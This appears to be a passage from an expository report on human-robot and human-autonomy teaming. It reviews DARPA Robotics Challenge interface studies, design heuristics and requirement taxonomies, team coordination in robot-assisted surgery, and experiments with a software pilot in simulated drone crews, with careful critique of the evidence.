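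The authors were also assessing their own entry, and they concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their usage figures are good evidence that the operator relied on the virtual arms and the adjustable scripts, but they don't show how well the same operator would have done with a simpler interface. Measuring the method's contribution would require giving several groups of engineers the same robot and the same nine months, and training only half the groups in the method. That would be very expensive for a test of a design method. A competition costs less but is a poor substitute.

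### What outside researchers found

DARPA appointed independent researchers, led by the company Boston Engineering, to study how people controlled the robots at the Finals. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) reports that 20 of the 23 teams let the researchers watch in their control rooms. To compare the teams, the researchers split each task into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and mishaps, and looked for correlations between these results and each team's methods.

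An earlier study led by the roboticist Holly Yanco, covering eight teams at the Trials, concluded that more automation, fewer operators and more sensor fusion led to better performance. Sensor fusion here means combining several kinds of data, such as a camera image, a laser scan and a model of the robot, in a single picture.

The result for automation did not hold at the Finals. Boston Engineering (2022) reports that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used, although DARPA had designed the event to favour autonomy, and that top teams used markedly different amounts. Some teams changed how their operators worked to suit the data limits, while others largely ignored them. This is weak evidence against autonomy in general, because teams chose their own level, presumably to suit their robots. It does count against the idea that a team could win simply by automating more.

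The comparison by number of operators was also inconclusive. The researchers still advised teams to use fewer operators or divide a large crew by function, so that whoever was in control kept a clear understanding of the situation. This advice is compatible with the finding from rubble exercises that a second person helps, because it concerns crews large enough for responsibility to become unclear.

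Sensor fusion was also hard to assess because 19 of the 20 teams used it, leaving only one team without it for comparison. Norton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that several fused displays with adjustable viewpoints helped, as did a good balance of work between the operator and the robot.

Of the interface techniques compared, only simulation before execution showed a statistically significant difference. Operators planned a movement on a virtual robot, as with IHMC's virtual arms, and inspected it from several angles before the real robot moved. According to Boston Engineering, highly trained teams that used such previews were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams "without".

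That finding is the best evidence from the competition for designing predictability into a robot, but it is still a correlation. The figure combines previews with training, and Boston Engineering does not make clear whether the comparison teams had practised as much. A well-organised team is likely to practise more and to find time to write a preview. Some teams that used previews had more mishaps as well as more successes, perhaps because they got further and attempted more. Previews are also unusually valuable over a slow connection, because an operator who can't watch a movement as it happens has to judge it beforehand.

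Another limitation is that developers had built most of the interfaces for their own use, and a newcomer might have found them very difficult. The researchers could not easily match the blocks and vertical lines on one team's display to the objects in front of its robot, though the team's operators may have read them easily. An interface can therefore make a robot observable to the person who programmed it but to hardly anyone else, which is a problem for users such as firefighters, who do not program their own robots.

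### Fourteen heuristics

An interdependence table yields requirements for one task and one team. Other researchers have tried to state requirements that apply to many systems. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents the most recent set, fourteen heuristics drawn from 120 articles. These rules of thumb for judging a design are grouped by the kind of thinking a team has to do.

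| What the team must do | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Notice events | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that patterns stand out |
| Make sense of them | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the real situation; put data in context |
| Adapt | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary; defer to people; let people take a larger or smaller part in the work |
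| Shift perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinate | Explain how the machine decides in general; explain its current decision; make modes and mode changes clear; make its behaviour predictable; reveal when it is out of step with the world |

The heuristic on predictable behaviour says that a display should let users "reasonably predict the future actions" of an automated system. Jalaeian and colleagues include predicting what data the system is likely to receive next, how it will probably respond, and how it may be changing over time. The cockpit certification rule also requires predictable behaviour, but the heuristic emphasizes the display's cues more.

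The heuristic on modes is more concrete. A mode is a state in which a system has particular goals and behaviour, like a phone's airplane mode. The display should always show the current mode, the system's goals in that mode, and the conditions that will trigger a switch to another. The system should also clearly notify users when the mode changes.

The last heuristic in the table is the hardest to follow. It says that a display must show when the machine has misinterpreted a situation, even if the machine cannot detect the error itself. For example, if mud covers a self-driving car's sensor, the car may treat a clear road as full of obstacles. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the machine's interpretation next to other information about the world, so that a person can see any mismatch. IHMC's virtual hose exposed an error in this way when it drifted away from the real one.

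Some of the heuristics conflict. Adding cues about future actions, modes and reasons makes it harder to keep important signals distinct and interruptions rare. The heuristics do not include a procedure for settling these conflicts, but an interdependence table can help designers resolve them by showing which cues support assistance that the team will use.

Jalaeian and colleagues revised the heuristics after two rounds of feedback from practitioners. Eight people with one to fifteen years of experience in human factors or design used an early version to evaluate five designs. Thirteen others, with up to 25 years of experience, then received training and evaluated two technologies each. They scored every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), gave written reasons and commented on the wording. The researchers identified common themes in the answers and revised the text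 again.

Jalaeian and colleagues present this process as a source of revisions, and it can make rules clearer and easier to use. It does not show that two evaluators would score the same product similarly, or that a high score predicts better teamwork. The researchers call for empirical evaluation in practice.

### Requirements in standards and research

A heuristic helps a designer judge a system, but a customer or regulator who wants to bind a supplier needs a requirement, usually a sentence with the word "shall". In July 2026, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues published a classification of such requirements, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. They collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, and sorted them into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones. To test the classification, they gathered another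 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six fields, such as healthcare and emergency response. Of these, 412 fitted an existing narrow category and the other 36 fitted only a broad one.

Status visibility requires a robot to show its health and its current and expected state. Mode-change notification requires that operators be told when the robot changes how it is working.

| Type of requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
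|---|---|---|
| Status visibility | 35 | 40 |
| Mode-change notification | 10 | 6 |
| Failure recovery | 11 | 1 |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 |
| Notice that a decision aid has reached its limits | 3 | 0 |

In both collections, about one requirement in ten concerned status visibility. Requirements for mode-change notices were far rarer, and none of the six in the second collection came from aerospace, emergency response or healthcare sources. This is especially surprising for aerospace, given how often pilots have lost track of modes.

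The counts measure how often people have written something down, not how important it is. One clear sentence about mode changes may be enough for a whole standard. But Mavridou and colleagues found the same scarcity for failure, restart and handover, and they interpret it as a real gap in how people specify human-robot teams. Their second collection relied heavily on research papers from a single conference, and researchers describing a prototype may have little reason to specify how it recovers from failure. The gap is still plausible, because "(Robin) Murphy's Law" predicts this kind of shortage.

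The collections also contain many more requirements about what robots should tell people than about what people should tell robots. Only 5 requirements in the first collection and 14 in the second dealt with making a person's state or priorities visible to the robot. All five experts the researchers interviewed thought it was essential for a robot to monitor its human teammates, but that this was difficult because software can measure movement more easily than intention or understanding.

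An engineer can use the classification as a checklist, sorting the requirements in a draft specification into the 21 categories and looking for empty ones. The experts thought it would be practical for this purpose, and two researchers who independently sorted the second collection agreed on 94 per cent of the requirements. Mavridou and colleagues have not yet tried it in large industrial projects, and they leave to later work how far engineers can turn the categories into verifiable requirements. Neither they nor Jalaeian and colleagues have tested whether people understand a robot better, or work with it more safely, when its designers have used their lists.

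### Making a requirement testable

A NASA standard that Mavridou and colleagues draw on requires a robotic system to notify its operator of mode changes in any safety-critical operation. If the developers of the robot that kept stopping in the Italian tunnel had worked under this rule, they could have met it with a line of text in a corner of the screen saying that autonomous driving had ended. The rule does not specify how soon the notice must appear or what it must contain, and nobody has to check that the operator understood the notice.

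A testable version needs a triggering event, a time limit, the content of the message, a description of the people and conditions in the test, and a pass mark. For the tunnel robot it could read as follows, with invented numbers:

- Within one second of any stop short of the destination, the operator's main screen shall show that the robot has stopped, why it has stopped (an obstacle, a lost position, a route still under calculation or a fault), and what it will do next if the operator does nothing.
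- Twenty trained firefighters who did not help to develop the robot shall each search a smoke-filled tunnel for victims while the robot makes 12 unannounced stops. Within five seconds of each message, they shall state the true cause and the robot's next action. They must be right on both points in at least 216 of the 240 stops.
- The firefighters shall find at least as many victims, on average, as in comparable searches without the new messages.

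The first item covers whether the data is available, which engineers can check from the robot's logs without involving firefighters. The second tests observability and predictability, and it excludes the developers because they could probably guess the cause from long experience with the robot. The third limits the coordination burden, since a message that everyone understands could still distract operators from the search.

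In a real project, the time limits should come from the task. Five seconds is stricter than necessary for a robot standing safely in an empty tunnel, but far too long for a car about to hand control back to its driver. One requirement in the first collection follows this principle by basing the timing of early failure warnings on how long the user needs to adjust to the extra work.

The pass mark should also allow for statistical uncertainty. A score of 216 out of 240 is 90 per cent, but with that many stops the uncertainty is about four percentage points in either direction, and more if a few firefighters account for most of the errors. A customer who needs to be confident that the true rate is at least 90 per cent would need a higher pass mark or a longer test.

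In some of the 12 stops, the robot should be wrong about its own situation. For example, dirt on its sensor might make it report an obstacle where the floor is clear. A firefighter who repeated that message would give the wrong cause, so a text message alone would do badly on these stops. The developers would have to give the operator a way to check the report, such as a picture of the supposed obstacle like the one on Fong's handheld computer.

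## Surgical robots in the operating theatre

In the DARPA competition, the rules kept operators out of sight of their robots and gave them a poor connection. A surgeon using a surgical robot is in the same room as the machine, the patient and the team, and has an excellent picture of the work, but still loses many of the cues that people at an operating table give each other. The robot removes these cues even though it makes no decisions of its own. The best-known model, the da Vinci from the American company Intuitive Surgical, is remotely controlled, and its instruments cut, hold and stitch as the surgeon moves two hand controls.

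In an ordinary keyhole (laparoscopic) operation, the surgeon stands beside the patient and works long, thin instruments through small incisions, watching video from a camera that an assistant usually holds. In a robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console with their face in a viewer. According to the review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the console is typically two to five metres from the patient. An assistant stays at the table to provide suction, hold tissue aside and change the instruments on the robot's arms. A scrub practitioner, often a nurse, prepares and passes the instruments.

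### What each person stops seeing

Surgeons convey a good deal without meaning to. *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room* (2017) describes how engineers who wanted to build a robotic nurse used sensors to record surgeons and nurses during a task that needed about 14 instruments. Nobody asked the surgeons to signal, but their posture, gaze and arm movements, together with their spoken requests, prompted the nurse's next action.

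At a console, the surgeon's gaze is inside the viewer and his or her back may be turned to the room. Samer Faraj, a management researcher, told Delve, a McGill University publication, that "the surgical robot exposed how heavily embodied our coordination is." The change affects each member of the team differently:

| Team member | Harder to perceive with the robot | What the equipment offers |
|---|---|---|
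| Surgeon | The feel of tissue; the patient's body; the robot's arms outside the patient; what colleagues are doing | A magnified, three-dimensional picture and direct control of the camera |
| Assistant | The surgeon's gaze and posture; when the surgeon needs help; his or her own instruments, if the camera points elsewhere | The camera picture on a nearby screen |
| Scrub practitioner | Which instrument the surgeon is about to want; whom the surgeon is addressing | The same picture, from which the next step can sometimes be guessed |
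| Anaesthetist | Whether the surgeon has noticed a change in the patient's condition | The same picture, and the surgeon's voice through a loudspeaker |
| Trainee at a second console | The surgeon's hand guiding his or her own | The surgeon's view, with an arrow the surgeon can move to point things out |

The shared picture is a large improvement over open surgery, where only people close to the incision can see the work, but a smaller one over keyhole surgery, where the team could already follow it on camera.

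The surgical team also doesn't all see quite the same picture. *Sensing (Co)operations* (Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues, 2019) describes an operation in which the surgeon complained that the image for his right eye was blurred. The screens around the room were sharp, so his colleagues could not see the fault until he sent his own signal to those screens. The assistant at the table eventually traced the blur to a kinked gas tube.

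Some signs of effort remain visible at the console. An assistant told Cheatle and colleagues that certain surgeons looked as if they were playing the accordion, and that anyone who glanced over could tell they were struggling. When their names appeared on the schedule, he checked that proper support was available.

### An instrument change before and after the robot

Suppose a surgeon in a keyhole operation has finished cutting and wants to stitch. The surgeon draws the scissors out and holds out a hand. The scrub practitioner has watched the cut on the screen and may already have the needle holder ready. The practitioner accepts the request and carries it out in one movement, by placing the instrument in the surgeon's hand. If it is the wrong instrument, the surgeon knows immediately.

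In robot-assisted surgery, the instruments are attached to arms that the surgeon can't reach. To change from scissors to a needle holder, the surgeon asks through the console's microphone, and someone at the table has to take the scissors off the arm and insert the needle holder before the surgeon can go on. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* contrasts this with other kinds of surgery, where the surgeon can sometimes make the change alone. During the change, the surgeon sees the inside of the patient but not the people doing the work. If nobody answers, the team may not have heard, may be looking for the instrument, or may be having trouble with the arm.

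In *What's going on there?*, Pelikan (2018) analysed surgeons' requests to colleagues turn by turn in 68 hours of recordings of open and robotic surgery. In open surgery, a request normally took two turns, with the surgeon asking and a colleague accepting by carrying out the request. In robotic surgery it usually took three, because the colleague said something like "yes" before starting. If that reply was missing or a delay went unexplained, the surgeon no longer knew the status of the request, and the team had to interrupt the operation to resolve the confusion by talking.

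The comparison is with open surgery, so it probably overstates the difference from keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon already looks at a screen instead of the patient. But a keyhole surgeon can still turn and see what a colleague is holding. Pelikan noticed that the robotic teams had much the same difficulties as people who work together over long distances, and she suggests a historical reason. Surgical robots grew partly out of military research into treating soldiers without a surgeon on the battlefield, and hospitals then installed this long-distance design inside a single room.

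### Teamwork in four British hospitals

The most detailed comparison with keyhole surgery comes from Rebecca Randell's group at the University of Leeds, which interviewed theatre staff at nine British hospitals and then observed operations at four. *How do team experience and relationships shape new divisions of labour* (Randell, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2021) reports 244 hours of observation covering 32 bowel operations, 21 of them with a robot. The researchers filmed eight of the robotic operations and one keyhole operation, and interviewed staff afterwards.

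Randell, Honey and colleagues (2017), in *A realist process evaluation of robot-assisted surgery*, scored each team on a standard scale from 0 to 6 for behaviour such as communication, coordination and monitoring. The average was 3.58 for the robotic operations and 3.57 for the keyhole ones, which does not support the idea that robots make teamwork worse overall. Nursing staff scored higher in the robotic operations, and anaesthetic staff scored lower. Scores were not significantly related to the proportion of an operation that used the robot.

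With so few operations, the true difference could plausibly be around 0.2 points in either direction. Teams also earn points on the scale for staying coordinated through behaviours such as speaking clearly and checking on one another. A team that had to talk more to reach the same understanding could therefore score as well as, or better than, one that needed only a glance. So the scores are good evidence that these teams coped, but weaker evidence that they did so without extra effort.

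In a keyhole operation, the assistant's steady job is to move the camera and hold tissue aside with a grasper. A surgeon with a four-armed robot can do both, so the assistant has less to do and finds it harder to tell when the surgeon wants help. In five of the eight filmed robotic operations, assistants asked before helping, with questions such as "Do you want some suction on that left side?" The researchers also saw a surgeon turn down help that an assistant had begun to give unasked. They saw neither behaviour in keyhole surgery.

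The surgeons were not always sure what they needed. When offered help, one who had done more than 100 robotic bowel operations said he might manage alone, then changed his mind and asked the assistant to lift the bowel. Even an assistant standing beside him could not have predicted a decision he had not yet made, so distance does not explain the exchange. The robot had changed who could do which job, and the team had not settled into a new routine.

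Control of the camera also moved from the assistant to the surgeon, so assistants who had once pointed it wherever they needed now had to ask for a view of their own instruments. One said, "Move that camera, I can't see." Both inexperienced and experienced assistants made such requests.

According to the 2021 article, the new division of work did not last when the same people went back to operations without a robot. The changes therefore probably came from the equipment rather than a general shift in how these teams behaved.

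### The assistant as eyes and ears

Cheatle and colleagues studied teams at two American teaching hospitals over 14 months. They observed 31 operations, 16 with a robot and 15 without, and filmed 12 of them with four cameras in the room. They also interviewed surgeons, nurses, assistants and representatives of the manufacturer. They did not score teamwork, so the study cannot establish whether the robotic teams did better or worse. It does show who took over the sensing that the surgeon could no longer do.

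Much of the monitoring fell to the first assistant, a specially trained nurse at the patient's side. One assistant described watching both the robot and the screen while listening to the anaesthetic monitors. If their pitch changed, he asked the anaesthetist whether everything was all right. He also watched for robot arms that were hitting each other or might injure the patient. A surgeon moving the tip of an instrument inside the abdomen cannot see how far the robot's arm swings outside. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a review, describes collisions between the robot's arm, the assistant's arm and the patient as common.

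The surgeon often could not check these things personally, because looking up from the viewer during a bleed could mean losing their place. One surgeon compared looking up to leaving a motorway, which a driver does only where it is safe to pull over.

Surgeons made up for some of their lost sense of touch by teaching themselves to judge the pull on a thread or the strength of tissue from small visual changes, such as fluid oozing from a stitch. A surgeon who had performed between 7,000 and 8,000 open hysterectomies said he could do one by feel with his eyes closed, but that the early days with the robot had been hard. Another, who never stopped missing the feel of tissue, reported also listening for unusual sounds while cutting.

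The shared picture let colleagues see problems that would have been hidden from most of them in open surgery. During one operation, the assistant and the scrub nurse thought an instrument was getting too close to the patient's bladder, and both called out. The surgeon curtly dismissed the warning and carried on. He later recalled another time a colleague had questioned his judgement, and conceded that the colleague might have been right. Everyone in the room could see what he was doing (observability), but differences in rank left them little power to change it (directability), and no display would remove those differences.

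### Speech, layout and experience

Teams mainly replaced the lost cues with speech. In the 2017 report, Randell and colleagues advise surgeons to get the assistant's attention before making a request and to encourage the team to say what they are doing and what worries them. They also advise the team to answer requests aloud. A spoken reply replaces the confirmation surgeons used to get from seeing a teammate take hold of an instrument. *RAS-NOTECHS*, which presents a way of scoring non-technical skills in robotic surgery, draws on research describing surgeons who insist on a repeat-back if no confirmation comes.

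Speech has not replaced all nonverbal communication in robotic surgery. The review *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites recordings by Tiferes and colleagues in which the surgeon and the two bedside assistants communicated mostly without words, helped by the picture on four screens. For example, an assistant who sees blood collecting can bring in the suction tube, and the surgeon sees it arrive. Another review, *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery*, reports that Tiferes and colleagues found considerably more speech when the surgeon could not see the scrub nurse. The two findings are compatible if teams use the picture for what happens inside the patient and talk about everything else.

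The evidence on layout is thinner. Some newer robots have an open console, which surgeons use without putting their face in a viewer. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* suggests that this may help surgeons notice when a patient is getting worse. That is reasonable, but an open console only partly solves the problem, because the surgeon still has to glance up and still sits metres away. Randell and colleagues listed the position of the console and the team among the questions for future research.

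Staff told the Leeds researchers that teams develop ways around the difficulties over time, and surgeons said they could concentrate fully when they trusted the assistant. One said that with other assistants he was "constantly looking" to see where they were pointing the instrument. However, the assistant's experience with the robot had no significant effect on the scores for coordination between surgeon and assistant. The researchers thought it mattered more whether the surgeon encouraged the assistant to speak up, which surgeons at two of the hospitals did repeatedly.

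A knowledgeable scrub practitioner could also make up for an inexperienced assistant. In one operation, the assistant was a junior doctor with little experience of either bowel surgery or the robot. Without leaving the console, the surgeon asked the scrub practitioner to help the doctor clean the camera, and later to explain how to use a locking clip. The practitioner did both, and the operation went on. Without this help, the doctor might have delayed it.

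### What the repairs cost

The direct loss of time was probably small. In the films, the Leeds researchers timed 65 requests for suction or help holding tissue aside. The median response took 11 seconds, with a range from 3 to 69. If these were all the requests of that kind, each robotic operation contained about eight. Even at 20 seconds each, the responses would take less than three minutes in total, while the filmed sessions averaged nearly six hours.

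In all eight responses that took less than seven seconds, the assistant had picked up the instrument or asked for it before the request. Assistants could therefore still anticipate what the surgeon wanted, at least when they saw a reason to on the screen. The slowest response came when a trainee did not know how to use a particular grasper and the scrub practitioner had to show him. In several other slow responses, the assistant reached the incision quickly but then struggled to bring the instrument into the camera's view. The study has no matching times for keyhole surgery, so it cannot show how much of the 11 seconds the robot added.

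The larger burden is on staff attention. The assistant has to watch the screen, the robot and the patient, and listen to the anaesthetist, while nursing staff take on teaching and relay work that is not in their job descriptions. The reduced workload at the table creates the opposite problem, since people with little to do may stop following the operation and respond slowly when the surgeon needs them. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports this kind of disengagement. Cheatle and colleagues saw staff outside the sterile area look at their phones during quiet periods.

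Tiferes and colleagues found that interruptions took up 20 per cent of operating time, according to *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, though not all of them resulted from lost cues. The review also cites a study by Schiff and colleagues in which each standard deviation of decline in communication, as staff perceived it, was associated with operations that took 31 minutes longer and an extra 51 millilitres of blood loss. Poor communication may have slowed the teams down, but a difficult operation with heavy bleeding could also make communication worse, or make staff remember it as worse.

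Some surgeons, however, told the Leeds group that the theatre was quieter with the robot and that they could concentrate better. The separation that hides a colleague's movements also shuts out distractions. Hospitals have other reasons to accept it. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* (Nyein, Canady and colleagues, 2025) lists better vision and precision for the surgeon, and less blood loss and a faster recovery for the patient. The review, published in October 2025, still lists communication among team members as a challenge of robotic surgery, more than a decade after the Leeds group began its study.

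### Distance and autonomy

The robot in these studies hides a person's actions, whereas the autopilot on flight 006 hid its own. This difference affects what a team can do about the problem, because a robotic surgeon knows what they will do next and can tell an assistant who cannot predict it. Most of the repairs described above depend on someone saying aloud what a teammate can no longer see.

Although the surgeon controls the da Vinci remotely, the robot filters out tremor and scales down the surgeon's hand movements. This steadies the instruments, but presumably also stops colleagues watching the screen from seeing a tired or nervous hand shake, as they might in conventional keyhole surgery. It is a mild version of the silent compensation that misled pilots, with much less at stake because the surgeon remains in control throughout.

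The machine also performs some movements automatically while the team prepares for an operation. Cheatle and colleagues describe how it projects a green cross onto the patient to show where it has placed the operating site, and a nurse corrects the position. The machine then moves its arms to find an arrangement in which they are unlikely to collide, flashes coloured lights and announces that nobody should move the table. These steps are easy to follow, partly because the team is standing around the machine with time to watch.

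Other information about the robot goes to people outside the room. At hospitals that subscribe to the manufacturer's support service, the da Vinci sends the company's engineers in California a coded record of events, including events as minor as a slight tremor in a loosening joint. An assistant said engineers could match a code to the moment when a surgeon had felt a small jerk in an arm. The record helps with repairs, but it doesn't help the assistant standing next to the arm.

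If software took over a step such as stitching, the surgeon would need the same kind of information as the assistant does now. Both would have to see which stitch came next, whether the software had correctly identified the tissue, and how close it was to aborting the step. The assistant could no longer get this information reliably by asking the surgeon. A spoken "yes" from the machine would confirm that it had received a request, but not that it had interpreted the anatomy correctly.

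The robotic nurse project from 2017 addressed only half of the predictability problem. Its software learned to predict from a surgeon's movements when the surgeon was about to want an instrument, but the engineers explicitly left out how people would predict the robot. A human nurse who reaches for the wrong instrument gives the surgeon a moment to object. A robotic nurse would do the same only if its movement showed early enough which instrument it was reaching for.

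Such a nurse would also depend on seeing the surgeon's posture, gaze and arms. If the surgeon sat at a console, it would lose many of the same cues as its human colleagues, unless engineers supplied them from sensors in the console.

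## A software pilot in a three-person drone crew

When software takes over a crew member's whole job, it also has to signal to its teammates what comes next. Between 2011 and 2016, Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona tested a program as the pilot of a simulated drone. Two people served as navigator and photographer and could communicate with the program only by text chat. These crews scored about as well overall as crews of three human novices, but they worked less efficiently at each target and exchanged fewer updates. The group's explanation is that the program did not volunteer information, and that its human teammates then stopped volunteering it too. The group's data support the claim about the program better than the claim about the people.

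### What each crew member had to pass on

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a task in which a crew had 40 minutes to photograph a series of targets, usually 11 or 12.

| Crew member | Job | What the others needed to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Plans the route | The next waypoint's name and type, its speed and altitude limits, and how close the aircraft must get |
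| Pilot | Controls speed, heading and altitude | The aircraft's current state, and whether it can meet the photographer's request |
| Photographer | Sets the camera and takes the pictures | The altitude and speed the picture requires, and whether it came out well |

At each target, the navigator first described the waypoint to the pilot. The pilot and photographer then agreed on an altitude and speed, and the photographer told both colleagues when the picture was good enough to move on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes the general point that information must reach the team member who needs it, not just others on the team.

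Researchers in this field call offering information unasked "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) equates effective communication in this task with anticipation, which means pushing. A pilot who reports reaching 2,500 feet just as the photographer needs to know saves the photographer from asking and waiting for a reply, which matters on text chat. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, half of which used chat, a message went unread for 10.5 seconds on average, so a question and its answer would take about 21 seconds plus typing time.

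Chat also gave the crew little of the incidental information that shuttle controllers picked up from their voice loops. The sender chose who received each message, and the pilot sat in another room. In one experiment, the researchers secretly cut the link between two crew members at set times. The crews mostly failed to notice, presumably because a broken chat link is hard to tell from a colleague who is too busy to reply.

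### Three kinds of crew

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and action. The agent had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, it averaged 889 points out of 1,000 for piloting, well above the average for human pilots.

For the main experiment, Cooke and colleagues recruited 70 people and formed 30 crews. The navigator and photographer were always newcomers. The pilot was the agent in ten crews, a third newcomer in another ten, and in the remaining ten an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions in a seven-hour session.

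| Average result | Agent as pilot | Newcomer as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
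| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The mission score started at 1,000 and fell with missed targets, time spent in alarm states and, above all, a low rate of good photographs. The scores of the agent's crews and the all-newcomer crews did not differ significantly, and *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports that the two performed equally well at this level. With only ten crews of each type, that is weak evidence that they were equal. The agent's crews, however, scored lower on the last mission than on the first, while the all-newcomer crews showed no significant change and the crews with an experimenter improved over the first four missions.

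In four of its 50 missions, the agent did not interact with its crewmates at all, even when they had sent it clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those four scores as missing data and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes the agent look better than it was, because a crew would care about a pilot that stops responding. It probably does not change the overall comparison, since counting all four missions as zero would lower the average only to about 270. However, the averages do not show that the agent's piloting scores varied about three times as much as those of the human newcomers.

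The researchers also introduced unexpected events, such as a new target mid-mission. Crews with the agent dealt with about 40 per cent of them. The published odds imply that all-newcomer crews dealt with roughly half, and crews with an experimenter roughly four in five. Only the crews with an experimenter differed significantly from the others. A further analysis, *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, found that crews with the agent reorganised least when conditions changed, measured across their messages, use of the controls and the aircraft's movements.

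### Did the agent's silence spread?

Cooke's group attributes these results to the agent's lack of a good model of what its colleagues needed and when they needed it. The agent could ask for what it needed to fly, but it gave the others few timely updates. The group thinks the navigator and photographer adapted to a pilot who communicated only when necessary and began to do the same. It calls this influence of one member on the others entrainment. Entrainment can also spread good habits. The experimenter offered and requested information at the right moments, and the group thinks the two newcomers learned from this without explicit teaching.

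The explanation is plausible, and the comparison with the experimenter's crews supports it, since the navigators and photographers were equally inexperienced in all three groups. But the experimenter was also the best at flying the aircraft, and that alone would have left the others with fewer problems to solve.

The drop in status updates doesn't show that the human crew members changed their behavior, because the counts appear to include the pilot's updates. If each member of an all-newcomer crew sent a third of its 19.3 updates, a silent pilot would lower the total to 12.9 even if the other two sent as many as before. Crews with the agent averaged 14.9, so the agent sending fewer updates could account for the entire drop.

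The timing also makes it harder to argue that people gradually learned from the agent to communicate less. For questions, the gap between the agent's crews and the others was largest in the first mission and narrowed later because the human crews learned to ask less. If people had gradually learned from the agent, the gap should have started small and grown. The published averages for status updates do not show how each group changed from mission to mission.

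Cooke and colleagues also write that the agent's crews did more pulling than pushing. But by count, those crews asked the fewest questions of all and sent more than twice as many status updates as questions. The experimenter's crews asked the most questions, partly because their pilot's script required it. So a high number of questions is not in itself a sign of poor teamwork. The repeated requests are easier to interpret, since somebody who asks twice did not get an answer the first time, but they were rare in all the crews.

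The instructions may also have reduced the number of messages. The agent had trouble with ordinary English, so the researchers gave its crewmates templates and advised them to put everything about a waypoint into a single message. Someone who follows that advice has less reason to send a quick update.

People may also behave differently because they believe a colleague is a machine. Cooke's group tested this with 20 crews whose pilots were all human, telling half of the navigators and photographers that the pilot was a computer program. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported a preliminary impression that crewmates ignored the supposed program and sent it terse messages. The full results did not support this. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages and had almost identical mission scores. Those who thought the pilot was a program rated the pilot more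 highly as a crew member. They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), though this difference was statistically weak. In a later analysis, Cooke's group found that these crewmates planned ahead less and processed targets less efficiently. Believing that the pilot is a program could therefore explain part of what happened in the crews with a real one.

A direct test would compare two groups of crews whose pilots fly equally well. Pilots in one group would follow a script to volunteer information, and pilots in the other would wait for questions. The researchers would count only the navigator's and photographer's updates in each mission. If these updates declined over successive missions only in crews whose pilots waited for questions, that would be good evidence that a pilot's silence leads teammates to share less too.

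### Failures of the displays and of the pilot

In later experiments, a trained experimenter in another room posed as the software pilot and imitated its way of communicating. This let the researchers produce the same failures for every crew. Cooke argued in a presentation that the method also lets developers design the technology around the crew's needs.

Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, analysed 22 crews who flew ten missions over two sessions. From the second mission on, the crews faced two kinds of failure. In an automation failure, the photographer's or the pilot's screen stopped showing information such as altitude and speed, so somebody had to get it from a colleague. In an autonomy failure, the supposed software pilot repeated a question a colleague had already answered, flew on before the photographer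 had taken the picture, or acted on a misunderstanding, for example by adjusting the altitude for the wrong target.

The researchers divided the crews into three groups by performance and counted how often per minute they offered and requested information.

| Crews | Offered: normal / display failure / pilot failure | Requested: normal / display failure / pilot failure |
|---|---|---|
| High-performing | 1.18 / 1.59 / 2.04 | 0.81 / 1.22 / 1.63 |
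| Medium | 1.12 / 1.43 / 1.57 | 0.68 / 1.04 / 1.26 |
| Low-performing | 0.94 / 1.42 / 1.50 | 0.85 / 1.35 / 1.39 |

All the crews communicated more when something failed. The best crews increased both their questions and their volunteered information most when the software pilot failed, whereas the weakest reacted to both failures in nearly the same way. Harrison and colleagues had expected good crews to replace questions with volunteered information under pressure, but these crews did more of both. The content of messages mattered more than their number, since the total did not distinguish the groups.

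Volunteering information did not necessarily cause the better performance. The researchers grouped the crews partly by how many failures they overcame, and a crew could overcome a failure only by communicating. Some of the requests were also part of the failure, because a pilot repeating the same question adds to the number of requests.

Over the missions, crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's failures. The failures varied in difficulty from one mission to the next, so the decline need not mean that people got worse at handling the pilot. Still, as in the London control room, a blank screen is easier to notice than plausible but wrong information. A pilot acting on a misunderstanding sends messages that look normal until the aircraft does something odd. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*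 that crews also lost trust in the pilot during these experiments, and that low-performing crews trusted it least.

### Old language software and poor crew behaviour

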